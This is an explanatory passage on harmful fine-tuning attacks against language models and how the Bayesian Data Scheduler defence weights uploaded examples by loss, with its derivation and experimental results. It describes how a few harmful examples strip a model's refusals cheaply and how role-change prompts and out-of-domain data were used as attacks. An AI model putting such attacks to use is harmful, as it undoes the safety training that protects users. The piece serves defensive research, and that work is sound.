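# Do harmful training examples from different domains share high loss and a common unsafe direction?

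## What harmful fine-tuning, loss and a shared direction are

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained language model on a smaller set of examples, to teach it a task or style its user wants. In harmful fine-tuning, some of those examples are harmful, typically a dangerous request followed by an answer that complies with it, and the training weakens the model's safety behaviour. Loss measures how badly the model predicts an example, and some defences give an example less influence the higher its loss. Whether such a defence works on kinds of harm it was not built for depends on what harmful examples have in common. One suggestion is that they all have high loss, and a stronger one is that they also change the model in the same direction.

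### Fine-tuning as a service

Usually, a customer uploads a dataset to a commercial provider, which trains a model on it for the customer to use. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), divides the provider's work into two stages. The provider first aligns the model, which here means training it to refuse harmful requests, and then trains it on the customer's data. Providers do not usually repeat the safety training afterwards, because doing so for every customer would be expensive and could undo some of what the model learned from the customer's data.

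The customer controls only the uploaded data, and the provider controls the training. The harmful ratio, written p, is the share of harmful examples in the upload. If p = 0.1 in an upload of 1,000 examples, 100 are harmful and 900 are ordinary. The provider does not know p. The customer may not be malicious, and Huang and colleagues think it is more common for a customer to collect harmful material by accident and not check for it, or not be able to. Even p = 0 is not entirely safe, since several research groups have found that training on ordinary data alone can make a model refuse harmful requests less often.

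*Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) credits Qi and colleagues with showing that fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples can raise the success rate of harmful requests above 90%, while the model keeps its general abilities. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that such an attack on a GPT model took five passes over ten examples and cost less than $0.20 in OpenAI fees.

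OpenAI, the literature's usual example of such a provider, is closing its fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Other companies have entered the market. Thinking Machines made its Tinker service generally available in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and the cloud company Crusoe launched a service that lets customers fine-tune an open-weight model on their own dataset and download the trained weights, according to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026). A provider that hands over the weights can protect only its own training run, because the customer can train the model again elsewhere.

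### What the defender has, and how researchers keep score

An obvious defence is to filter the upload. Huang and colleagues tested one moderation model (a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe) and found that it passed 7.71% of harmful examples and rejected 3.64% of harmless ones. On the upload of 1,000 described above, it would miss seven or eight harmful examples and remove about 33 harmless ones. So researchers also look for defences that work during training.

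For this, the provider needs an alignment dataset, which pairs harmful requests with safe answers. Many defences also assume the provider has a set of harmful requests with harmful answers, which it uses to rehearse the attack. Huang and colleagues say this rehearsal data must differ from the attacker's data, because defending against an attack the provider already held would prove nothing. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that doesn't need rehearsal data, the Bayesian Data Scheduler (BDS), which learns a weight for each uploaded example during training. Because BDS has no sample of the attack beforehand, it has to rely on some property that distinguishes harmful examples wherever they come from. The paper's hypothesis is that this property is their loss.

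Only a defender with access to the uploaded examples can use loss-based weighting, because it requires computing each example's loss. *Antibody* (2026) assumes a provider with full control over the fine-tuning process, whereas *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) assumes a defender who never sees the upload and must harden the model in advance.

Two measurements recur in the experiments. The harmful score is the percentage of a model's answers to harmful test prompts that a moderation model classes as unsafe, so lower is better. Some groups instead use GPT-4 as the judge or search the answers for stock refusal phrases, so their scores are not directly comparable. Fine-tune accuracy is the model's accuracy on the task the customer wanted it to learn. A defence has to do well on both, since a model that learned nothing from the customer's data would be safe but no better at the task.

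Hu and colleagues measured the effect of harmful fine-tuning with no special defence. They aligned Llama2-7B, an open-weight model with about seven billion weights, and then trained it on 1,000 examples. Some came from SST2, a task of labelling the sentiment of sentences, and the rest were harmful examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset.

| Harmful ratio p | Harmful score (%) | Fine-tune accuracy (%) |
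|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 81.5 |
| 0.05 | 21.9 | 91.7 |
| 0.1 | 33.7 | 93.1 |
| 0.15 | 49.3 | 92.7 |
| 0.2 | 61.7 | 92.9 |

A customer who looked only at accuracy, in the right-hand column, would see no sign of trouble. Accuracy is lowest with clean data. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the safety training, which makes the model less able to learn, an effect that harmful examples weaken. These results come from a small model whose safety training consisted of imitating sample answers. Commercial models get more extensive safety training, although the attack that cost less than $0.20 worked on one of them.

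### Loss

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The per-example loss compares those probabilities with the response in the training example. For a request x and a response y of T tokens, it is the average negative log-probability:

$$\ell(x,y;\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

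Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training changes, and y_{<t} for the part of the response before token t. The logarithm is natural. Only the response's tokens count towards the loss, though their probabilities also depend on the request.

If a model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their negative logarithms are about 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30. These add up to 3.10, so the mean loss is about 1.03, and the last token contributes about three quarters of the total. If a response instead has 99 tokens at 0.9 and one at 0.1, the mean loss is only about 0.13. A long response can therefore contain one very unlikely token and still have a low loss.

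Loss measures how improbable a response is under a particular model at a particular point in training, not how harmful the response is. An example's loss can therefore fall from high to low after an hour of training. Huang and colleagues tracked such changes in Llama2-7B. Fifty passes over the alignment data brought the loss on that data almost to zero, and later training on uploads with more harmful data raised it again. Training on harmful examples lowered the loss on those examples and on harmful examples that were not in the training data, whereas training on SST2 raised the loss on harmful data only slightly.

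So a statement that harmful data "have high loss" has to specify which model the loss is measured on. In the hypothesis, it is the safety-aware model, which is trained on the alignment dataset and the weighted upload together. The alignment data keep training it to refuse while the upload trains it toward other behavior.

### Gradients, landscapes and directions

Training uses the gradient to set the direction in which the weights change. The gradient is a list with one entry for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training takes a small step in the opposite direction to lower the loss. With only two weights, the loss forms a hilly landscape where each position is a pair of weights, the height is the loss, and the gradient points straight uphill. A real model has billions of weights, but the same idea applies. Each training example has its own landscape,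 and a dataset's landscape is the average over its examples.

An example's loss is a single number, and its gradient is a vector with a size and a direction. Two examples can therefore have the same loss but gradients that point in different directions.

Cosine similarity compares two such lists, or vectors. It is their dot product (multiply matching entries and add up the results) divided by the product of their lengths:

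$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way, such as (3, 4) and (6, 8), through 0 for vectors at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (4, −3), to −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect it. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so even a value of 0.2 would be well beyond chance. But vectors from one model are not random, and they may resemble each other because all the examples are in English or all are answers to questions. Evidence that harmful examples share a direction therefore has to show that they resemble each other more than they resemble harmless examples of the same form.

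The word "direction" has two meanings in this literature. A direction in weights is a change to the model itself. One can compute it by subtracting the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it, or by taking the gradient of a single example, which gives the direction of a single training step. Hu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both train with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, so any such direction in their experiments lies in the changes those matrices make.

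A direction can also be defined in a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text. Activations vary by text and by layer, and each layer of Llama2-7B has 4,096 of them per token. Researchers can compare a model's activations on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning to check whether they shifted in a common direction.

Two datasets can share a direction in the activations without sharing one in the weights, and vice versa. Suppose part of a model multiplies its input by one weight and then by a second, both equal to 1. Raising the first weight to 1.1 has the same effect on the output as raising the second to 1.1, but the two changes are at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0. Two harmful datasets could likewise change different weights and shift the activations in the same way. Conversely, the same change to the weights may shift the activations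 differently for different prompts.

Huang and colleagues calculated how far harmful fine-tuning moves a model's activations on the alignment data, and found that this distance grows with the harmful ratio. The distance is a single number, so it isn't evidence of a direction. They also present a two-dimensional plot in which the activations seem to drift one way at high harmful ratios, but the plot was made with t-SNE, which distorts distances and angles to flatten the data. The harmful examples also all came from BeaverTails, so the plot doesn't show whether harmful data from other sources would produce the same drift.

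### One hypothesis, three claims

Hu and colleagues tested their defence on out-of-domain attacks, in which the harmful training data differ in source and kind from the alignment dataset. The defence still worked, and they concluded that harmful data across domains "exhibit shared 'unsafe behavior' in the loss landscape", which gives those data higher loss and hence lower weights. This conclusion is about how high the loss is. The idea of a common unsafe direction is closely related but requires a further inference, so the hypothesis is best treated as three claims.

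- The loss claim: harmful examples of every domain have high loss under a safety-aware model.
- The direction claim: harmful examples of different domains move the model along the same line, or within the same small set of lines, in weights, gradients or activations.
- The transfer claim: a loss-based weighting therefore works on attack domains it has not met.

One can test the loss claim by computing the loss of harmful examples from many sources and comparing it with the loss of the ordinary examples in the same upload. The comparison matters because the defence weights examples by relative loss, so it cannot distinguish harmful examples from ordinary ones if both have equally high loss. Losses cannot establish the direction claim, which is about a vector. Testing it requires cosine similarities or a similar measure, with harmless data as the baseline.

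The transfer claim is about what a defence does. Researchers can test it by running the defence on a new kind of attack and recording the harmful score and the fine-tune accuracy. It does not depend on the direction claim, because a rule that uses only losses would work just as well if every harmful domain moved the model in a different direction, provided the losses were high. A good result against an unfamiliar attack therefore supports the transfer claim for that attack, but does not show whether the domains share a direction.

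Researchers hold roughly four views on these claims. Hu and colleagues argue that harmful data from every domain have high loss because they conflict with what the model learns from the alignment dataset. A narrower explanation is that the high loss comes from contradicting a refusal the model was trained to give, so harmful data that contradict no such refusal could have ordinary loss. A third view is that harmful training data share a direction inside the model. This would help explain emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data such as insecure code. Opponents of this view argue that the direction depends on the training data, so a direction found with one harmful dataset may be of little use against another.

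## How the Bayesian Data Scheduler turns loss into a weight

Hu and colleagues call the weight that BDS learns for each uploaded example a safety attribute, although the standard version of the algorithm computes it from nothing but the example's loss. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Draw a small batch of examples from the alignment dataset and another from the upload.
2. Change the model to lower its loss on both batches, multiplying the loss of each uploaded example by its weight.
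3. Compute the losses of the uploaded examples under the changed model, and use them to revise the weights.

Most of the experiments ran for 20 passes over the data. BDS has no separate alignment stage, so the model trains on the alignment data in the same run that sets the example weights.

Hu and colleagues derive these steps from a Bayesian model rather than proposing them as a rule of thumb. One approximation in the derivation determines what the weights depend on.

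### A posterior over models and weights

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over the unknown quantities, and combines it with data to give a posterior distribution. BDS has two sets of unknowns: the model's parameters θ (its own weights, as opposed to the examples') and a list w with one number w_i for each uploaded example z_i. The data are the alignment dataset D_safe and the upload D_ft. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is proportional to a product of four factors:

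$$p(\theta,w\mid D_{\text{ft}},D_{\text{safe}})\;\propto\;p(D_{\text{safe}}\mid\theta)\;\,p(D_{\text{ft}}\mid\theta,w)\;\,p(D_{\text{ft}}\mid w)^{-1}\;\,p(\theta,w)$$

This factorisation assumes that, once the model is known, the alignment data carry no further information about the example weights. The alignment data can therefore affect an example's weight only by changing the model, which changes the example's loss. The scheduler never compares an uploaded text directly with the alignment texts.

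To get from probabilities to losses, Hu and colleagues use a standard conversion, e raised to the power of minus the loss:

$$p(D_{\text{safe}}\mid\theta)\propto\prod_j e^{-\ell(z_j^{\text{safe}};\theta)},\qquad p(D_{\text{ft}}\mid\theta,w)\propto\prod_i e^{-\sigma(w_i)\,\ell(z_i;\theta)}$$

An alignment example with a loss of 0.1 contributes a factor of about 0.90, and one with a loss of 3 contributes about 0.05, so the posterior favours models that predict the safe answers well. The function σ converts w_i into the weight used in training. If that weight is 0, example i's factor is 1 whatever its loss, so it has no influence on θ.

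The prior p(θ, w) treats θ and w as independent. It gives θ a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, which amounts to weight decay (a common penalty on large parameters), and leaves w unconstrained. Because losses are never negative, shrinking the weights w always makes the upload look more probable. The remaining factor, p(D_ft | w)⁻¹, is meant to offset this.

### Noisy gradient steps

Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a model with billions of parameters. BDS instead draws samples from it by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a method that Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. It repeats one update many times:

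$$[\theta,w]\;\leftarrow\;[\theta,w]+\frac{\eta}{2}\nabla_{\theta,w}\log p(\theta,w\mid D_{\text{ft}},D_{\text{safe}})+\sqrt{\eta}\,\epsilon$$

Here η is the step size and ε is fresh Gaussian noise. The gradient moves θ and w toward more probable values, and without the noise they would climb to a peak of the posterior and stop. With η = 0.01, the update multiplies the gradient by 0.005 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the gradient dominates only where the posterior is steep. Near a peak the values wander, and in the long run the share of steps they are in each region is proportional to its probability. The constant omitted by the "∝" sign doesn't affect the update, because the logarithm turns it into an added constant, whose gradient is zero. The method is "stochastic" because each step estimates the gradient from a batch instead of the full data.

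For the model's parameters, the update comes to

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\eta}{2}\nabla_\theta\Big(\log p(\theta)-\sum_j\ell(z_j^{\text{safe}};\theta)-\sum_i\sigma(w_i)\,\ell(z_i;\theta)\Big)+\sqrt{\eta}\,\epsilon$$

Apart from the noise, this is ordinary training on a mixture of the two datasets, with weights on the uploaded examples.

Hu and colleagues cite a theorem that SGLD converges to the true posterior. One of its conditions is, roughly, that the posterior falls off fast enough as θ and w become extreme. Their recommended version of BDS does not meet this condition because it uses the softmax function for σ. Softmax depends only on the differences between the w_i, so adding 1,000 to every w_i leaves the posterior unchanged. They also trained the model with a variant of the Adam optimiser, which rescales each step, whereas the theorem covers steps without this rescaling. The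 theorem therefore does not guarantee that BDS, as they ran it, samples from the posterior, so the case for the method must rest on its experimental results.

### From a loss gap to raw loss

The correction factor requires the probability of the upload averaged over all possible models. In its place, Hu and colleagues use the probability under a single model θ̂, the one that best fits the weighted upload. They call θ̂ the safety-agnostic model, because it has no alignment data to fit, and θ the safety-aware model. Leaving out the prior, the noise and constant multipliers, the update for an example's weight is then

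$$w_i\;\leftarrow\;w_i-\big(\ell(z_i;\theta)-\ell(z_i;\hat\theta)\big)\,\sigma'(w_i)$$

where σ′ is the slope of σ. The difference in brackets is the loss gap. It is large when a model trained only on the upload predicts the example well and a model trained on the alignment data too does not. That pattern suggests a conflict between the example and the safety training, so the weight falls.

Suppose a harmful answer has a loss of 3.0 under θ and 0.2 under θ̂. A harmless poem in the same upload has losses of 3.0 and 2.6, because its wording is hard for any model to predict. The gap is 2.8 for the harmful answer and 0.4 for the poem, so if both start with the same weight, the harmful answer's weight falls seven times as fast.

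BDS never trains θ̂, however. Hu and colleagues set its loss to zero, arguing that a model fitted to the upload would have almost no loss on it. The loss gap then becomes the raw loss, and the weight update is

$$w_i\;\leftarrow\;w_i-\ell(z_i;\theta)\,\sigma'(w_i)$$

Under this rule, the poem and the harmful answer lose weight at the same rate, so a benign example can lose weight just because it is difficult.

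The approximation is reasonable for one-word sentiment labels, which a large model can easily memorise, but less reliable for long and varied answers. It also weakens for any example that has already lost most of its weight, because θ̂ is fitted to the *weighted* upload and that example has little influence on the fit. When both models predict a benign example equally well, its loss gap is zero, so the exact rule leaves its weight unchanged. Its raw loss is still positive, so the approximate rule lowers its weight. The approximate rule therefore needs another mechanism to keep all the weights from shrinking together.

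Xu, Lee and colleagues (2024) had already encountered this problem in *A Bayesian Approach to Data Point Selection*. Their method picks useful training data and was not designed for safety, but BDS follows it closely. It omits the correction factor from the start and arrives at nearly the same update. In their first experiments most weights drifted to zero, so they added a prior that holds the sum of the weights near a target. The prior had to be strict, because on an image dataset with half its labels wrong, a loose version gave mislabelled images more weight than correctly labelled ones.

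The two methods also differ in what a low loss means. Xu and colleagues' trusted dataset is a small sample of the task the model should learn, so a low loss suggests that an example resembles that task. In BDS the trusted dataset consists of safe answers to harmful requests, which look nothing like a customer's sentiment labels. BDS can still work if the labels have lower losses than the harmful answers, but the derivation doesn't guarantee that they will. Hu and colleagues assert it, arguing that benign data agree better with the alignment dataset.

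*Towards Accelerated Model Training via Bayesian Data Selection* (Deng, Cui and Zhu, 2023), another forerunner, keeps the comparison between two models that BDS drops. It scores an example by how much more probable its label becomes when the model is also trained on trusted data. A confusing image whose label stays unpredictable either way gets a low score, however high its loss. Deng and colleagues reward a large gap between the models because their comparison model is trained on trusted data, whereas BDS penalises one because θ̂ is trained only on the suspect upload. They approximate the posterior with a Gaussian around the current parameters instead of sampling by SGLD, and use an existing pre-trained model in place of one trained on trusted data. A provider has no existing substitute for θ̂ and would have to train a second model on each upload to measure the gap.

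### The softmax update

BDS prevents the weights from all shrinking by making them compete. The softmax function divides the exponential of each w_i by the sum of all the exponentials:

$$s_i=\frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}}$$

The weights s_i are positive and add up to 1. Raising w_i increases the example's own weight at a rate of s_i(1 − s_i) and reduces the weight of every other example k at a rate of s_i s_k. Writing ℓ_i for the loss of example i under the safety-aware model, the effect of w_i on the weighted loss of the whole upload is

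$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\sum_k s_k\ell_k=s_i(1-s_i)\,\ell_i-\sum_{k\neq i}s_i s_k\,\ell_k=s_i\Big(\ell_i-\sum_k s_k\ell_k\Big)$$

The update goes in the opposite direction, to lower the weighted loss:

$$\Delta w_i\;\propto\;-\,s_i\,\big(\ell_i-\bar\ell\,\big),\qquad \bar\ell=\sum_k s_k\ell_k$$

So an example gains weight if its loss is below the weighted average and loses weight if its loss is above it.

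An upload of four examples might have losses of 0.5, 0.7, 3.0 and 3.2, with each example starting at a weight of 0.25. The weighted average loss is 1.85. The last column shows the weights after one noiseless update with a multiplier of 1, which is far larger than the learning rate of 0.005 used in the experiments.

| Loss | Loss minus average | Update to w_i | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.35 | +0.34 | 0.33 |
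| 0.7 | −1.15 | +0.29 | 0.32 |
| 3.0 | +1.15 | −0.29 | 0.18 |
| 3.2 | +1.35 | −0.34 | 0.17 |

With the new weights the average falls to 1.47, so an example now needs a lower loss to gain weight. If the losses never changed, the average would eventually drop below 0.7. The example with that loss would then start losing weight too, and almost all the weight would end up on the example with the lowest loss. In practice the losses change because the model learns the examples that carry weight, and training ends after a limited number of steps. The high fine-tune accuracy of BDS suggests that its weights did not become this concentrated.

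The table assumes that BDS has all four losses at once. With batches of ten from an upload of 1,000, the formula lowers the weights of nearly all the examples in the batch and slightly raises those of the other 990. Over a full pass, these changes add up to roughly the same result, and examples with below-average loss end up with higher weights.

Each update is also proportional to the example's current weight. A weight of 0.01 rises or falls 25 times more slowly than a weight of 0.25, so a benign example that loses its weight early takes a long time to regain it. Hu and colleagues prove a related result about early mistakes for the simpler rule that uses w_i itself as the weight. Their theorem bounds how far the final weights stray from those that a clean sample of the customer's task would have produced, and an error at step t of T contributes to the bound in proportion to T − t.

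Giving harmful examples too much weight early on could also create an error that compounds. A harmful example that keeps some weight trains the model to comply, which lowers the losses of harmful examples and so raises their weights. *Antibody*, a later defence that also weights examples, tries to prevent this drift before fine-tuning begins. During alignment, it simulates the drift by moving the model a fixed distance in the direction that lowers its loss on harmful examples, and it adds a training objective meant to keep the example weights effective after such a move. This requires harmful rehearsal data, which BDS does not use. In BDS, only the alignment data, which enter every update of the model, counteract the drift.

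### A fixed total to share out

Because softmax weights add up to 1, any weight that one example loses goes to the others. BDS can therefore move influence from harmful examples to benign ones, but it cannot reduce the influence of the upload as a whole. If the upload contains only harmful examples, any weight that one loses goes to other harmful examples. For example, if four harmful examples have equal weights and losses of 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4, the average loss is 3.1, and the two examples below it gain weight. If all the losses are equal, the weights do not change.

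In that case, only the alignment data in the mixture protects the model. An ablation (an experiment that removes one component of a method) gives an idea of how much that data can help. At p = 0.3, Hu and colleagues got a harmful score of 11.2 when they mixed the two datasets without weights, and 1.2 with the weights. Undefended fine-tuning scored 61.7 even at p = 0.2. Most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning in this setting therefore seems to come from training on both datasets at once, and the weights remove most of the remaining harmful score.

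BDS kept the harmful score to 1.8 even when the entire upload was harmful (p = 1). But Hu and colleagues used 5,000 alignment examples in that test instead of the usual 1,000, to make the defence more stable. The result is good evidence for training with plenty of alignment data, but it is little evidence about the weights, because the upload had no benign examples to weight more heavily.

The balance between the datasets also depends on a scale factor. In the update for θ, each alignment example has a weight of 1, while the softmax weights of the whole upload add up to 1. As written, 1,000 uploaded examples would together count for as much as one alignment example. For their plots, Hu and colleagues multiply the softmax weights by the size of the alignment dataset, which gives an average weight of 1 when the two datasets are the same size. Such a multiplier doesn't change the ranking of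 the examples, but in training it would determine how strongly the upload as a whole influences the model. When every uploaded example is harmful, that overall influence is the most important factor.

### Other transformations and priors

Hu and colleagues compared softmax with two alternatives on SST2 uploads with p = 0.1. The identity function uses w_i directly as the weight. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−w_i)), converts each w_i separately into a number between 0 and 1. Neither normalizes the weights across examples, so every positive loss pushes a weight down.

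| Function | Update to w_i, up to a constant | Harmful score (%) | Fine-tune accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | −s_i(ℓ_i − average) | 1.2 | 93.7 |
| Sigmoid | −σ(1 − σ)ℓ_i | 16.7 | 92.2 |
| Identity | −ℓ_i | 16.5 | 0.0 |

Hu and colleagues' explanation is that benign and harmful examples lose weight together, which amounts to discarding the customer's data. The accuracy of 0 with the identity function fits this explanation. Llama2-7B also scores 0 on SST2 before any fine-tuning, because it does not answer in the required format, so we would expect a model that learned nothing from the customer's data to score 0. The sigmoid result fits less well. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, so that model clearly learned from the data.

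The harmful scores are harder to explain. A model that ignored the upload would learn only from the alignment data and should have a harmful score near 1, yet the identity version scored 16.5. Its weights may have gone below zero, which the identity rule allows. Training would then push the model away from the uploaded examples, with unpredictable effects on its other answers. The ablation shows that softmax works much better than the alternatives, but it doesn't establish why they fail.

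The prior on w made a similar difference. The harmful score was 1.2 with no constraint on w and between 20.1 and 21.8 with five different Gaussian priors, while accuracy barely changed. All five scores are worse than the 11.2 that unweighted mixing gave with three times the share of harmful data. Hu and colleagues suggest that a Gaussian prior restricts the weights when the defender does not know the harmful ratio, but loosening the prior did not clearly help. With a mean of 0.1, standard deviations of 0.1, 1 and 10 gave harmful scores of 20.2, 21.8 and 20.1, even though the loosest prior pulls on the weights 10,000 times less strongly than the tightest. Something other than the strength of the prior therefore seems to raise the harmful score, and adding a prior looks risky for anyone adapting the method.

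The starting value of w_i, by contrast, hardly mattered. Harmful scores stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 for values from 0.001 to 10. This is expected because adding the same number to every w_i doesn't change the softmax output, so all these runs began with identical softmax weights. The 0.4-point spread is better read as a rough measure of how much the harmful score varies between equivalent runs.

### The neural scheduler

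The version described so far, which Hu and colleagues call the scalar scheduler, stores one number per example. A pass over the data took 2.04 minutes, only slightly longer than the 2.01 for ordinary fine-tuning and well below the 6.42 for Booster, a defence that simulates attacks during alignment. But because each number belongs to a particular example, BDS has to learn weights for new examples from scratch when a customer adds data.

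The neural scheduler replaces the list of numbers with a function. A small language model with 125 million parameters reads an example, averages its internal representations over all the tokens into a list of 768 numbers, and passes these through one final layer to produce w_i. If φ stands for the scheduler's parameters and N for the function it computes, then w_i = N(z_i; φ), and training changes φ in place of the individual w_i:

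$$\phi\leftarrow\phi+\frac{\eta}{2}\nabla_\phi\Big(\log p(\phi)-\sum_i\sigma\big(N(z_i;\phi)\big)\,\ell(z_i;\theta)\Big)+\sqrt{\eta}\,\epsilon$$

The loss still supplies the training signal. By the chain rule, each example's softmax update passes back through the network and changes φ so that w_i rises or falls. Because all the examples share φ, a change that lowers the weight of one harmful answer tends to lower the weights of similar texts too. This is called amortised inference, in which one learned function can be applied to any number of examples. Xu and colleagues had used a weight network for the same purpose, though theirs was a single layer on top of representations from the model being trained. They found that individual weights did slightly better than the network on an image task with noisy labels.

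The neural scheduler had a harmful score of 1.7 on the SST2 upload it was trained on, compared with 1.2 for the scalar version, and both had an accuracy of 93.7%. On new data, it computes weights from the text without measuring losses. Its low harmful scores on datasets it was not trained on, all below 3, are therefore evidence that it learned to recognise features of the texts, but only indirect evidence about how high their losses would be.

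## The view that harmful data from every domain incur high loss

Hu and colleagues, who presented BDS at NeurIPS 2025, proposed this hypothesis to explain why BDS held up against attacks it had no sample of. They argue that harmful data, whatever the attacker's strategy, tend toward "incurring higher loss within the loss landscape of safety-aware models", so BDS gives those data lower weights.

Hu and colleagues start from the alignment data, which keep training the model to give safe answers to harmful requests. An example that pairs a harmful request with a compliant answer conflicts with this training, so the model should assign that answer a low probability, which means a high loss. A sentiment label does not conflict with the training and should have a lower loss. This reasoning does not depend on the source of the harmful example, so it should also apply to domains the alignment dataset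 does not cover. Hu and colleagues contrast this common "unsafe behavior" with a "safe behavior" that benign datasets share, and they take the two together as support for the idea that examples have safety attributes that carry over from one dataset to another.

They also say BDS is adaptive because it learns its weights from the current upload and so needs no estimate of the harmful ratio. This reason assumes less than the hypothesis does, since it requires only that the harmful examples in a given upload have higher losses than the benign examples in that upload, even if this fails in other uploads.

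A comparison with DSIR, an existing data-selection method, supports using loss as the signal. DSIR resamples a dataset to favour examples whose text resembles a reference dataset. With the alignment dataset as the reference, its harmful scores on four tasks were between 46.2 and 58.6, worse than the 14.8 to 40.7 from fine-tuning with no special defence. This is probably because the alignment dataset is full of harmful requests, so the harmful uploads resemble it more than sentiment labels do. BDS scored 2.0 or less. Its losses depend on the answer as well as the request, and harmful examples differ from alignment examples in their answers.

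### The out-of-domain test

The out-of-domain test used BeaverTails for the alignment data and two other datasets for the attack data. RealToxicityPrompts contains prompts likely to elicit toxic continuations, and AdvBench contains harmful instructions, each with the opening words of a compliant answer. Hu and colleagues compared BDS with Booster, the defence that simulates attacks during alignment.

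| Attack data | p | BDS harmful score (%) | Booster harmful score (%) | BDS fine-tune accuracy (%) | Booster fine-tune accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.1 | 1.5 | 26.8 | 93.9 | 93.1 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.3 | 1.9 | 28.4 | 93.4 | 91.9 |
| AdvBench | 0.1 | 0.8 | 18.2 | 93.5 | 92.3 |
| AdvBench | 0.3 | 0.9 | 19.5 | 92.7 | 91.9 |

BDS scored 1.1 on a clean SST2 upload, so all four of its scores are close to the lowest we could expect. The table is good evidence that BDS works against these two attacks, so it supports the transfer claim for those cases. It is much weaker evidence for the loss claim, because it omits the losses and weights of the RealToxicityPrompts and AdvBench examples.

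The test has no undefended run, so it is also hard to tell how strong the attacks were. Booster's scores suggest they may have been fairly weak. When the harmful examples came from BeaverTails, Booster's score rose from 8.3 at p = 0.1 to 40.6 at p = 0.3. With the other two sources, the same increase in p raised its score by less than two points, and at p = 0.3 both damaged Booster less than BeaverTails did.

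The choice of test prompts may be part of the reason. Hu and colleagues calculate the harmful score from 1,000 instructions in the BeaverTails test set and mention no other test set for the out-of-domain attacks. If they used the same instructions for those attacks, the table shows how much training on harmful data from other domains weakened refusal of BeaverTails requests, which are the kind the alignment data cover.

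In that case, BDS could have scored well even if the loss claim were false. If the toxic continuations had no higher loss than the sentiment labels, BDS would leave their weights unchanged, and the model would learn to continue toxic sentences. But the alignment data would still train it to refuse BeaverTails requests, so its harmful score could stay near 1. Of the two attack sets, RealToxicityPrompts is the stronger test of the hypothesis because its form differs greatly from that of BeaverTails, while AdvBench also consists of harmful instructions. However, Hu and colleagues do not describe how they turned the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts into requests and answers.

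Recording the missing measurement, the average loss for each data source, would have taken almost no extra work, because BDS already computes the loss of every uploaded example during the run to set the weights.

### Harmful ratios and weight distributions

BDS also remained effective when Hu and colleagues began each fine-tuning example with a prompt telling the model to take on a new identity. Its score stayed between 1.5 and 1.7 at harmful ratios from 0.1 to 0.8, while Booster's rose from 16.2 to 77.4.

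With ordinary BeaverTails attacks, they tested ratios from 0 to 1, using five times the usual amount of alignment data at p = 1:

| Harmful ratio p | BDS harmful score (%) | Booster harmful score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 8.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 40.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 77.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 75.9 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 76.6 |

A rule based on the average loss can work even when 90% of the upload is harmful and harmful examples dominate the average, because the softmax update changes the ratio of benign to harmful weights according to the difference between their losses. Suppose benign examples have a loss of 0.5, harmful ones have a loss of 3.0, and all start with equal weights. If 10% of the examples are harmful, the average is 0.75, so harmful examples are 2.25 above it and benign ones 0.25 below. If 90% are harmful, the average is 2.75, so harmful examples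 are only 0.25 above it and benign ones 2.25 below. The difference between the groups is 2.5 in both cases, so the ratio of a benign weight to a harmful weight starts to grow at the same rate.

This works only while the harmful losses stay high. At p = 0.9, the model trains on nine harmful examples for every benign one before the weights have time to separate. Huang and colleagues found that training on harmful examples also lowers the losses of other harmful examples. The flat scores suggest that the alignment data kept those losses high for long enough.

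Hu and colleagues also plotted the weights BDS had learned at ratios from 0.2 to 0.9. Most benign examples had high weights and almost all harmful examples had low ones. All examples start with the same weight and there is no prior on the weights, so apart from noise, an example ends with a low weight only if its loss was above the weighted average for much of training. The plots are therefore good indirect evidence that BeaverTails examples had higher losses than the benign examples in the same uploads. There are no such plots for RealToxicityPrompts or AdvBench.

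The benign data matter just as much as the harmful data, because the rule compares their losses. At p = 0.1, BDS had harmful scores of 1.1 on AGNEWS (sorting news articles by topic), 2.0 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 2.3 on AlpacaEval (open-ended instructions). GSM8K and AlpacaEval have longer answers than AGNEWS, and longer answers are harder to predict. Their higher harmful scores would fit a smaller gap between benign and harmful losses, but the scores differ by little more than those of equivalent runs.

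Two further tests varied the amount of data. BDS scored 1.3 on an upload of 10,000 examples, 3,000 of them harmful (p = 0.3). With only 100 alignment examples and an ordinary upload, BDS scored 1.7 and Booster scored 62.2. So BDS does not depend on a large alignment dataset, at least at low harmful ratios.

### How much the weights contribute

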